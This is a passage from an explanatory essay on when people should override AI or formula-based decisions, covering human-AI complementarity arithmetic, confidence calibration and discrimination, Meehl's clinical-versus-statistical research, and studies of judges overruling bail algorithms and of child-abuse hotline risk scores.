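# When people are more accurate than AI, when AI is more accurate, and how the AI's confidence changes the answer

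## Accuracy, confidence and overriding: the terms and a worked example

Whose judgement should stand when a person disagrees with an AI system's decision? The question comes up when software and a radiologist read the same scan differently, when a judge doubts a computed risk score, and when a reviewer thinks an automated monitor has missed something. Psychologists were already comparing clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas in the 1950s. AI systems now include language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose, and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps.

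In a common arrangement, described in Li and Steyvers's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the AI makes a recommendation that the human "may accept or override". Overriding an AI means replacing or stopping its decision after seeing it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that overseers can "disregard, override or reverse" an output or halt the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article does not specify when they should do so.

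Relative accuracy is how often the person is right compared with the AI, and it is meaningful only if both have judged the same cases. A specialist who sees the difficult referrals will have a worse record than software run on every patient, but may still be the better judge. Even a fair comparison doesn't settle who is right in a particular case. Li and Steyvers note that a good score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) gives users broad guidance but does not show how reliable a particular answer is. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person 70%, it makes sense to go with the AI when nothing else is known about the case. Usually something else is known, even if it is only that the person disagrees with the AI.

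### One hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 cases separately, and the right answers become known later. Both are right on 60 cases, only the AI is right on 20, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on the remaining 10. The AI is therefore right on 80 cases and the person on 70.

If the person overrides the AI at every disagreement, the pair scores 70. If the person never overrides, the pair scores 80. A perfect selector, an imaginary rule that picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, would score 90, missing only the cases that both got wrong. The main question is how much of the gain from 80 to 90 anyone can achieve in practice.

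Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, set out the bookkeeping. They call the cases where only the human is right the "opportunity" and the cases where only the AI is right the "risk". Starting from the AI's score, each override in the opportunity adds a point and each override in the risk takes one away:

score of the pair = AI's score + errors rescued − right answers spoiled

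In the example, the risk is twice the opportunity. A person who overrides the AI at random in half of those 30 cases corrects 5 of its errors but replaces 10 of its right answers with wrong ones, which lowers the pair's total to 75 correct. A person who overrides it twelve times and is right eight times raises the total to 84. Choosing between the person's and the AI's answers can improve on the more accurate of the two by at most the smaller of opportunity and risk, which is 10 here.

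The scores of 80 and 70 do not by themselves fix that number, because they leave open how far the mistakes overlap.

| | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Both wrong | AI's score | Person's score | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Person never right where the AI is wrong | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Never both wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 70 | 100 |
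| Shi and colleagues, % of items | 49.8 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 78.0 |

The bottom row comes from real judgements. Shi and colleagues gave paid raters 3,957 items, ranging from factual questions to transcripts of AI agents that might be misbehaving, and took the raters' most common answer as the human verdict. Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, answered the same items. The people and the model were about equally accurate, but a perfect selector would have beaten both by more than twelve points. These results make people look better against AI than they would in general, because the researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70% and rejected several that models had nearly solved. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found less room for improvement from combining people and AI on tasks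 where the AI was well ahead. The model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of items, and the majority of raters was right on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items.

Error correlation measures how much the person's and the AI's mistakes overlap. It is 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same cases and 0 when the mistakes of one don't help predict the mistakes of the other. In the worked example it is about 0.2. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives the example of two radiologists who are each 75% accurate. Their errors might correlate at 0.80 if they trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb, or at 0.40 if they bring different expertise. By the ordinary correlation formula, a perfect selector would be right about 79% of the time with the first pair and about 86% with the second.

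People and machines seem to err differently. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people and image-recognition networks to label photographs overlaid with visual noise, and estimated the correlation between the scores underlying their answers. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models, where errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model and 0.60 between two models. A person can therefore give a more useful second opinion on an AI's answer than an equally accurate second AI.

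Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. In the example, the pair would need at least 81 correct answers. Some researchers use a different test. Steyvers and colleagues, for instance, asked whether a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of machines. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one way of working together on one task and dataset, so achieving it on X-rays would not establish it for contracts. The paper also allows for a joint answer that neither party proposed at first. A discussion might therefore solve some of the 10 cases that both got wrong, so the ceiling of 90 applies only to choosing between two finished answers.

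### Where a confidence figure comes from

The person needs some sign of which cases those 10 are. Li and Steyvers mention explanations, the user's own idea of how the AI behaves, and confidence scores, which they consider especially valuable. Confidence here means the probability that an AI or a person assigns to their own answer being right, however one obtains the number. People can give a rating, and there are three usual ways to get the number from a language model.

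The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. The prompt requests a figure along with the answer, and the reply includes something like "I'm 70% sure". This works with any model that returns text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) warns that the figure is produced in much the same way as the rest of the reply. It may be right on average without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular question.

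Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Xu and colleagues collected 20 answers to each question. On multiple-choice items, they took the most frequent option as the model's answer and its share of the 20 as one measure of confidence, so 17 matching answers would give 85%. With free-text answers, the software must first group replies by meaning, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Twenty answers also cost about twenty times as much as one. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) points to a similar idea in psychology, a theory that people's sense of certainty comes from the consistency of the candidate answers their minds generate.

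Researchers with access to a model's workings can measure its confidence without using the figure it writes. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of "B" can serve as its confidence in B. On an open question, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the word "True". They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Shi and colleagues point out that most leading models do not give outsiders the access that probes need.

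These methods can give different numbers for the same answer, so a claim that an AI was "90% confident" means little unless the reader knows which method produced the number.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two tests for such a number. The first is whether stated confidence matches actual success, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This is called calibration. The second is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by being higher when the answer is right. This is called discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity in psychology.

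An AI's confidence can easily be calibrated without being informative. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives 70% confidence for every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a forecaster who always quotes the base rate is calibrated but uninformative.

Now take an AI with the same 70 right answers that attaches 90% to fifty of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other fifty, of which 25 are right. Its calibration is again perfect, but a person with time to check only fifty answers could now check the low-confidence half and find 25 of the 30 errors, compared with about 15 in a random fifty. An AI can also be badly calibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it attached 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong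 ones, anyone who had noticed the pattern would know exactly which answers to check.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The AI that always gives 70% scores 0.5, the one that gives 90% or 50% scores about 0.74, and the one that gives 99% or 98% scores 1. Medical papers often use AUROC for a different quantity, which is how well a system separates sick people from healthy people.

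Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Language models asked directly for their confidence tend to give figures that are too high, but if past answers at 95% were right only 80% of the time, a developer can relabel them 80%. Li and Steyvers note that such rescaling often works for calibration, while better discrimination typically requires changes to the model or its training. This is because rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence does not change the AUROC, which measures discrimination.

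In the 100 cases, the benefit of handing low-confidence cases to the person depends on the AI's discrimination. If low confidence marked exactly the AI's 20 errors, the person would correct 10 of them without losing any right answers, and the pair would score 90. If it instead marked 24 cases, 12 of them errors and 12 of them right answers, the AI would score 12 on these. The person, who is right on half of the AI's errors and three-quarters of its right answers, would score about 15 if that record held for the marked cases, and the pair would score 83. Handing over 24 cases picked at random would lower the score by about two points from the AI's 80.

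### Overriding and routing

Routing assigns each case to the AI or to a person by a rule set in advance. An override happens after the AI has decided and depends on the person's judgment of that case. Xu and colleagues tested several routing rules. The simplest used the AI's answer when its confidence reached a threshold and the person's answer otherwise. In principle, the threshold should be at the crossing point, the level of AI confidence at which the person and the AI are equally accurate. The researchers chose the thresholds on 40% of the questions and scored the rules on the other 60%. Their routing raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a small part of the possible 8.9-point gain.

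The order of events also affects the person's judgement, because someone deciding whether to override the AI has already seen its answer and may be influenced by it. A person who receives a routed case can answer it without seeing the AI's answer. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the person alone would have done better. The European Commission text calls the tendency to over-rely automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

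A rising score can hide a drop in how many of the AI's errors a person corrects. Suppose the person in the example now sees the AI's answers first, and goes along with them on 12 of the 20 cases that only the AI had right and on 6 of the 10 that only the person had right. The person's own score rises from 70 to 76. But the person is now right on only 4 of the cases the AI gets wrong, so the perfect selector's score falls from 90 to 84. Shi and colleagues gave raters two kinds of AI help, and with one of them the raters' overall accuracy rose while they corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

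This arithmetic gives every mistake the same weight, but in real decisions mistakes are rarely equally serious. Lin and colleagues contrast an agent that opens the wrong file, which is easy to fix, with one that sends an email to the wrong person.

There are three main views on when a person should override an AI. The first is that people should rarely do so, because they will introduce more errors than they correct. The second is that people should override the AI whenever they judge it right to, because a person should have the final say. The third is that people should override the AI when its own confidence is low. These views disagree about which tasks people do better than AI, whether an AI's confidence indicates when it is wrong, whether people can tell when to override it, and how the seriousness of a mistake should affect the decision.

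## The case for rarely overriding the machine

The advice to leave a machine's decision alone is older than AI and comes from psychologists who compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, a professional reads the file, may interview the person, and forms a judgement. In statistical or mechanical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, so anyone who applies it to the same file gets the same answer. The rule may be an equation fitted to past cases or a count of the points in someone's favour.

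### Meehl's tally and the 136 studies

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered the early comparisons in a 1954 book, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* excerpts at length. He counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria were. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reclassified the exception as a tie because the study's statistics were flawed.

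In the oldest of these studies, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess looked at 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the length of the sentence, and used the number of favourable facts to predict whether they would succeed on parole. His predictions of success were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. His predictions of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. Burgess's method also produced a prediction for everyone, while the psychiatrists left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided.

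In a study by Sarbin, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The university's counsellors predicted the same grades using those two numbers as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The equation's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. Meehl treated the result as a draw, which still means that the extra information did not make the counsellors more accurate than the equation.

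Melton's study of 543 students provides more direct evidence about overriding. Eleven of its fourteen counsellors were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate by margins too small to be significant. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation alone. The statistical evidence for this finding was borderline, but a much later meta-analysis of human-AI combinations found the same on average.

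Meehl was careful about generalizing from these results. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of one of three things: success in training, return to crime, or recovery from severe mental illness. Readers also knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a larger meta-analysis of studies on human health and behaviour, resolved some of these doubts. It covered 617 comparisons from 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to job performance and the bankruptcy of firms. The clinician and the formula had to predict the same cases. The formula never had information that the clinician lacked, and in most studies the clinician had more.

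| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 | 47% |
| About equal | 64 | 47% |
| Clinician clearly more accurate | 8 | 6% |

"Clearly" here means a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% accuracy. Grove and colleagues found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no field or profession in common, so they did not reveal a kind of prediction in which people could specialise. Experience and years of training made little difference.

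These figures show that professionals rarely beat formulas, though almost half the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl count the ties in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. However, the tally does not show how often the two were wrong on different cases, so even where they tied, a person may be able to correct some of the formula's errors.

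### Why a simple rule can beat an expert

To make a prediction, an expert has to notice the relevant facts and then combine them. Meehl describes a study in which skilled readers of case files were good at the first step but bad at the second. They rated several features of each client's first interview, and a crude index built from those ratings correlated 0.52 with the client's later progress in a fresh sample of 47 cases. The readers' own overall predictions from the same interviews were no better than chance.

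According to Grove and Meehl, when people combine facts, they give some too much weight and others too little. They also apply their own weights inconsistently, so the same person may reach a different verdict on the same file on a different day.

Inconsistency alone can make an expert less accurate than a model of that expert. Suppose each score that a judge gives has two parts: a steady policy, which is the weight the judge normally puts on each fact, and random variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. An equation fitted to the judge's past scores keeps the policy and drops the variation. The judge's own accuracy is then

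judge's correlation with the outcome = policy's correlation with the outcome × √(share of the variance in the judge's scores due to the policy)

If an equation that models the judge's policy has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome and explains 64% of the variance in the judge's predictions, the judge's own correlation with the outcome is only 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40, where 0.8 is the square root of 0.64. The equation uses only information the judge had, and it can be built without knowing the outcomes.

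The psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported this effect in 1970 among clinicians who diagnosed patients from a personality test. Equations fitted to their diagnoses were usually more accurate than the clinicians. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found the same with a university committee that selected graduate students. Grove and Meehl also cite work by Dawes and others in which equations with equal or even randomly scrambled weights predicted remarkably well. A formula's advantage therefore seems to come more from applying a reasonable policy every time than from finding the best one.

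The derivation assumes that whatever the equation leaves out is noise. But a judge may also depart from their usual policy because they have noticed something real about the case, and then the equation leaves out useful information.

### What a disagreement implies

When a person and a formula give the same answer, they are equally right, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. Grove and Meehl use this to argue that if clinicians were usually right when they contradicted the formula on a yes/no question, they would be more accurate overall. Comparative studies show that they are not, so clinicians cannot usually be right when they contradict the formula.

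The size of the effect is easy to work out for two judges whose errors are independent. Call the AI's accuracy a and the person's accuracy h. The chance that only the AI is right is a(1 − h), and the chance that only the person is right is h(1 − a). On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so

P(AI right, given disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the AI's accuracy is a = 0.9 and the person's is h = 0.8, they disagree on 26 cases in 100. The AI is right in 18 of these (69%) and the person in 8. A person who knows only the two averages should therefore defer to the AI when they disagree.

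The odds in favour of the AI are 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1. To justify an override, the person needs further evidence about the case that is more than 2.25 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The bar rises quickly as the AI improves. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | AI right when they disagree |
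|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32 | 50% |
| 90% | 26 | 69% |
| 95% | 23 | 83% |
| 99% | 21 | 96% |

The assumption most likely to be false is that the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent. Some cases are hard for everyone, so errors tend to overlap. This usually strengthens the case for deferring to the AI, because overlap removes equal numbers of cases from the "only AI right" and "only person right" groups, which leaves the AI with a larger share of the remaining disagreements. If the errors of the 90% accurate AI and the 80% accurate person had a correlation of 0.4, close to the 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found between people and a language model, the AI would be right in about 80% of disagreements. Whatever the overlap, the more accurate of the two is right more often when they disagree on a yes/no question.

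On questions with more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. If the AI is right 60% of the time and the person 50%, with independent errors, the AI is right in between 43% and 60% of disagreements. Its answer is still more likely to be right than the person's, but looking for a third answer may be better than choosing either.

The most dangerous assumption is that the averages apply to the case at hand. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time on some recognisable type of case. If the person is still right 80% of the time on that type, the AI is right in only 27% of disagreements, and the person should override it. The AI's average may also come from cases unlike the ones it now handles. And h measures people working alone, so it doesn't describe someone who has seen the AI's answer and objects only in selected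 cases. Those objections might be right more or less often than the formula implies.

Grove and Meehl raise a version of this last point against their own argument. Some disagreements come from a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, such as a broken leg when the formula predicts a trip to the cinema. Others come only from the person's inconsistency. If the second kind is more common, it could hide a small number of good overrides. Grove and Meehl therefore advise clinicians to set a high threshold for overriding a formula, but not to rule it out. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether deliberate overrides improve accuracy.

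### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Bail decisions have since provided some of the best evidence. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites it as influential evidence that algorithms can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. It was still unclear whether a judge who sees the algorithm's advice, and may overrule it, does better than the algorithm by itself.

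Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided whether to release a defendant before trial, between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges saw a report with the algorithm's scores and recommendation, along with information it did not use, such as a detailed description of the charge and any signs of mental illness. They usually decided from this report, before a hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes.

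They overruled the algorithm often. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

Scoring these overrides is difficult because the decision being studied determines which outcomes can be observed, a problem statisticians call selective labels. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. Judges also differ in how lenient they are, and a strict judge may see little misconduct because few defendants go free, even if the judge is no good at telling who is dangerous.

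To deal with the differences in leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They set a judge who released 80% of defendants against a rule that would release the 80% with the lowest risk scores:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

This measure counts only disagreement with the algorithm about who is risky, so a judge who trusts the algorithm's ranking but prefers to release more or fewer people scores zero.

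The misconduct rate among people the judges released is on record, but the algorithm's rate has to be estimated because the judges detained some of the people it would have released. The researchers used the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random among defendants arrested at the same time and place, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they released was close to the rate for the whole group. For each such group, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone. Repeating this for a range of risk scores gave an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's level of leniency.

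By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 points. Judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release, with a standard error of 14 points. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released, so on average the judges were not detaining the riskier people.

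The result depends on extending those lines correctly. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed extreme values for the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% did worse, so it is unlikely that the judges were just concentrating on the most serious crimes. The city's algorithm was a simple points system, and 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm built with the method of Kleinberg and colleagues.

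The remaining 10% of judges did better than the city's algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify which judges were in that 10%, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who had at least a 90% probability of underperforming with all the others. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so the difference was not just luck.

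Both groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The researchers modeled each group's decisions from the facts that the algorithm used, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as Goldberg's result would suggest, but the stronger judges did better than theirs, so what their model left out was useful information rather than noise.

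In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger group reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker group reported giving more weight to race. Court records also showed that the weaker judges were less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well.

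Vivid events also affected the weaker judges. In the four shifts after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all the judges, most of the extra detentions were of people the algorithm rated as low-risk, and the misconduct rate barely changed.

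The skilled minority is a reason not to ban overrides altogether, but it gives an individual judge little reason to override. Without a record of past results, a judge in this city had about a one-in-ten chance of belonging to that minority, and long experience did not improve the odds. Grove and Meehl likewise argue that clinicians who think the research doesn't apply to them need a track record to support that claim.

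Evidence from other fields is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They also cite work suggesting that doctors depart from medication guidelines for themselves and their families, perhaps because they know better. Even in bail decisions, a trial elsewhere had the opposite result.

### Tasks that suit a formula

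One objection is that these tasks suit a formula unusually well. Each case comes with the same few facts, and predictions can be checked against a single outcome recorded later. The meta-analysis could include only studies that scored both methods against such an outcome. Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because its legal aim is narrow. They point out that judges may pursue several aims at sentencing, while the algorithms often predict outcomes relevant to only some of them. A judge who departs from the algorithm there may be serving another legitimate aim rather than misjudging the risk. College admissions raise the same difficulty.

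The part of the objection about inputs is weaker than it looks, because a formula can use impressions if someone records them in a standard form. In 1941 Wittman built a scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings, some as subjective as a psychiatrist's view of the patient's character type. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the 56 full remissions, while the psychiatric staff predicted 52%. For the 139 patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. People still had to observe the patients, but the scale was better at combining the observations.

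Changing conditions are a more serious problem. An equation fitted in one clinic may do worse in another. Grove and Meehl answer that clinicians also bring habits from wherever they trained, and that a clinic can easily check a formula by counting its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That check works when conditions change slowly, but after a sudden change a person may see at once that the old pattern no longer holds, while the count will take months to show it.

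The argument for yielding to the machine loses its main premise when nobody measures the outcome, because the disagreement formula needs values for a and h, and those come from a record of results. That doesn't make the person the better judge, since the person's accuracy is also unknown. Language models can read a whole case file as ordinary text, so nobody has to reduce it to 21 facts first. But a user deciding whether to defer to one still needs a record of how often the model and people have each been right on similar cases.

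## The case for keeping the human's final say

Supporters of a human final say can accept that formulas are usually more accurate, because their argument concerns individual cases. A person looking at a case may know something that the machine has no way to take into account. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, so someone has to be free to act on them when they come up.

### The broken leg

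Meehl himself gave the standard example of when a person should overrule a formula. A formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should disregard the formula, however good its record, because almost no one in that record had a broken leg.

A fact like a broken leg can make an observer more accurate than a formula in one case while barely changing the average accuracy of either. Suppose the formula predicts that each of 1,000 people will go out, and 900 do. Five of the 1,000 have just broken a leg, and all five stay at home. An observer who makes a forecast for everyone is right about those five and 80% of the other 995, or 801 people in total. The formula is right about 900 people but wrong about all five with broken legs. If the observer overrides the formula only for those five, the pair is right 905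 times.

The odds that the man will go are 9 to 1, so a fact can reverse the forecast only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A broken leg easily passes that test. Looking tired might be twice as common among people who stay at home, which would lower the odds to 4.5 to 1 and the chance of going to 82%, so the formula's forecast would still be more likely to be right.

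Meehl warned that people find such exceptions too often. If the observer also overrides the formula for 50 people who look tired, and 41 of them go to the cinema anyway, the observer corrects 9 errors but makes 41 correct predictions wrong. The pair's total of correct predictions falls from 905 to 873, which is worse than the formula alone. A broken leg is unusual because anyone can check it and its effect on a trip to the cinema is obvious. Most facts that lead people to override a formula are harder to establish and less decisive.

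Researchers can test whether overrides reflect real extra information by comparing cases that had the same score. If the person knows something useful, the cases they overrode will turn out differently from the ones they left alone. That difference is not enough to justify the overrides, because on a yes/no question they raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. In the example, tired people do stay at home more often than others with the same forecast, but the observer is still wrong to override the forecast because someone is tired.

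This comparison needs a record of the overrides, but some are never recorded. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions in the United States. In Virginia, the officers who prepare risk scores for the court may override the tool's recommendation if they justify it in writing. Many of the workers also described informal ways of changing the tool's inputs or outputs. When scoring whether defendants had a job, one officer did not care whether they declared the income, because what mattered to the officer was whether work gave their time some structure. That may be good judgement, but it alters the score without being recorded as an override, so nobody can check later whether it helped.

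### One judge, with and without a risk score

The best evidence for this view from the courts comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 first arrests from the trial. At a first hearing, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the arrested person must pay to go free. A points system called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns those scores into a recommendation. The judge received the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided the other half without them.

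The researchers counted two kinds of error. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because of the same selective labels problem that affected the mid-Atlantic bail study.

Randomisation gets round this problem when the aim is only to compare the judge with and without the score. Since chance alone determined which cases came with a score, both halves should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, and appears in the records as a right decision, or gets cash bail, and is a hidden false positive. If one group shrinks, the other must grow by the same amount:

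change in false positives = −(change in signature bonds followed by no new crime)

Suppose that 60 of every 100 cases end in a signature bond and no new crime when the judge decides without the score, and 57 do when the judge sees it. The score has then led to 3 more false positives per 100 cases, and the researchers can calculate this without knowing how many false positives there were to begin with.

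The tool's score never decided a case alone in this trial, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. When the judge gave a signature bond, the records show how the person behaved, and therefore whether cash bail would have been a mistake. When the judge imposed cash bail but the tool recommended a signature bond, how the person would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results for the tool that were consistent with the data. This range was narrow enough to be useful because the tool usually recommended the harsher option when it disagreed with the judge.

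When the judge decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, the decision differed from the tool's in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points but had no significant effect on either kind of error. Following the tool in every case would have produced more false positives than the judge did, with no clear difference in false negatives. The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, and asked it for a decision in each case. Its decisions would also have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's.

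These results favour the judge less than they first appear to. If both kinds of error count equally, the comparison between judge and tool is inconclusive. The judge does clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a signature bond followed by a new crime. The tool did not do clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also found no sign that the judge was especially good at choosing which recommendations to override. Llama 3 had only a short list of facts to work from, and its result is weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026. Ben-Michael and colleagues present the findings as an illustration of their method, because the data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases.

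### Why the two bail studies disagree

In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The Wisconsin result may differ partly because of which judge was studied, since that trial evaluated only one, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*. Some of the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic study outperformed their algorithm, so it would not be surprising if the Wisconsin judge did too.

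The mid-Atlantic study also looked at the decision to release instead of the type of bond, and counted missed court dates as well as new arrests as outcomes. The two courts used different tools.

The most important difference between the studies is probably how they dealt with harshness. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so only the ranking of defendants mattered. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the tool's actual recommendations, so a tool that ranked people well but recommended cash bail too often would do badly. The invented figures below show how much this can matter for 100 defendants, 25 of whom would commit a new crime on a signature bond.

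| Who decides | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Signature bond, then new crime | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Tool, following its own recommendations | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Tool, limited to the judge's rate of cash bail | 20 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

In the invented case, the judge makes 29 errors, while following the tool's recommendations would produce 33. If the tool recommended cash bail only as often as the judge imposes it, it would make 25. Both studies could therefore be right about the same courtroom, and the best remedy there would be to make the tool's recommendations more lenient. The tool's harshness does prevent some new crimes in the invented case. The Wisconsin data show no clear benefit of that kind, although 1,891 cases may be too few to reveal one.

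### Call workers and a faulty score

A more direct test of whether people notice when a machine is wrong comes from child protection. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-abuse hotline staff a tool that used public records to score most calls from 1 to 20. The score estimated the risk that a child would later enter foster care or be the subject of another call, and staff used it to help decide whether to send an investigator. If the foster-care score was 18 or higher, the default was to send one, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to.

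A software fault then gave the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real history, so some calls came with the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all the calls the tool marked for default investigation, but 57% of those it marked by mistake.

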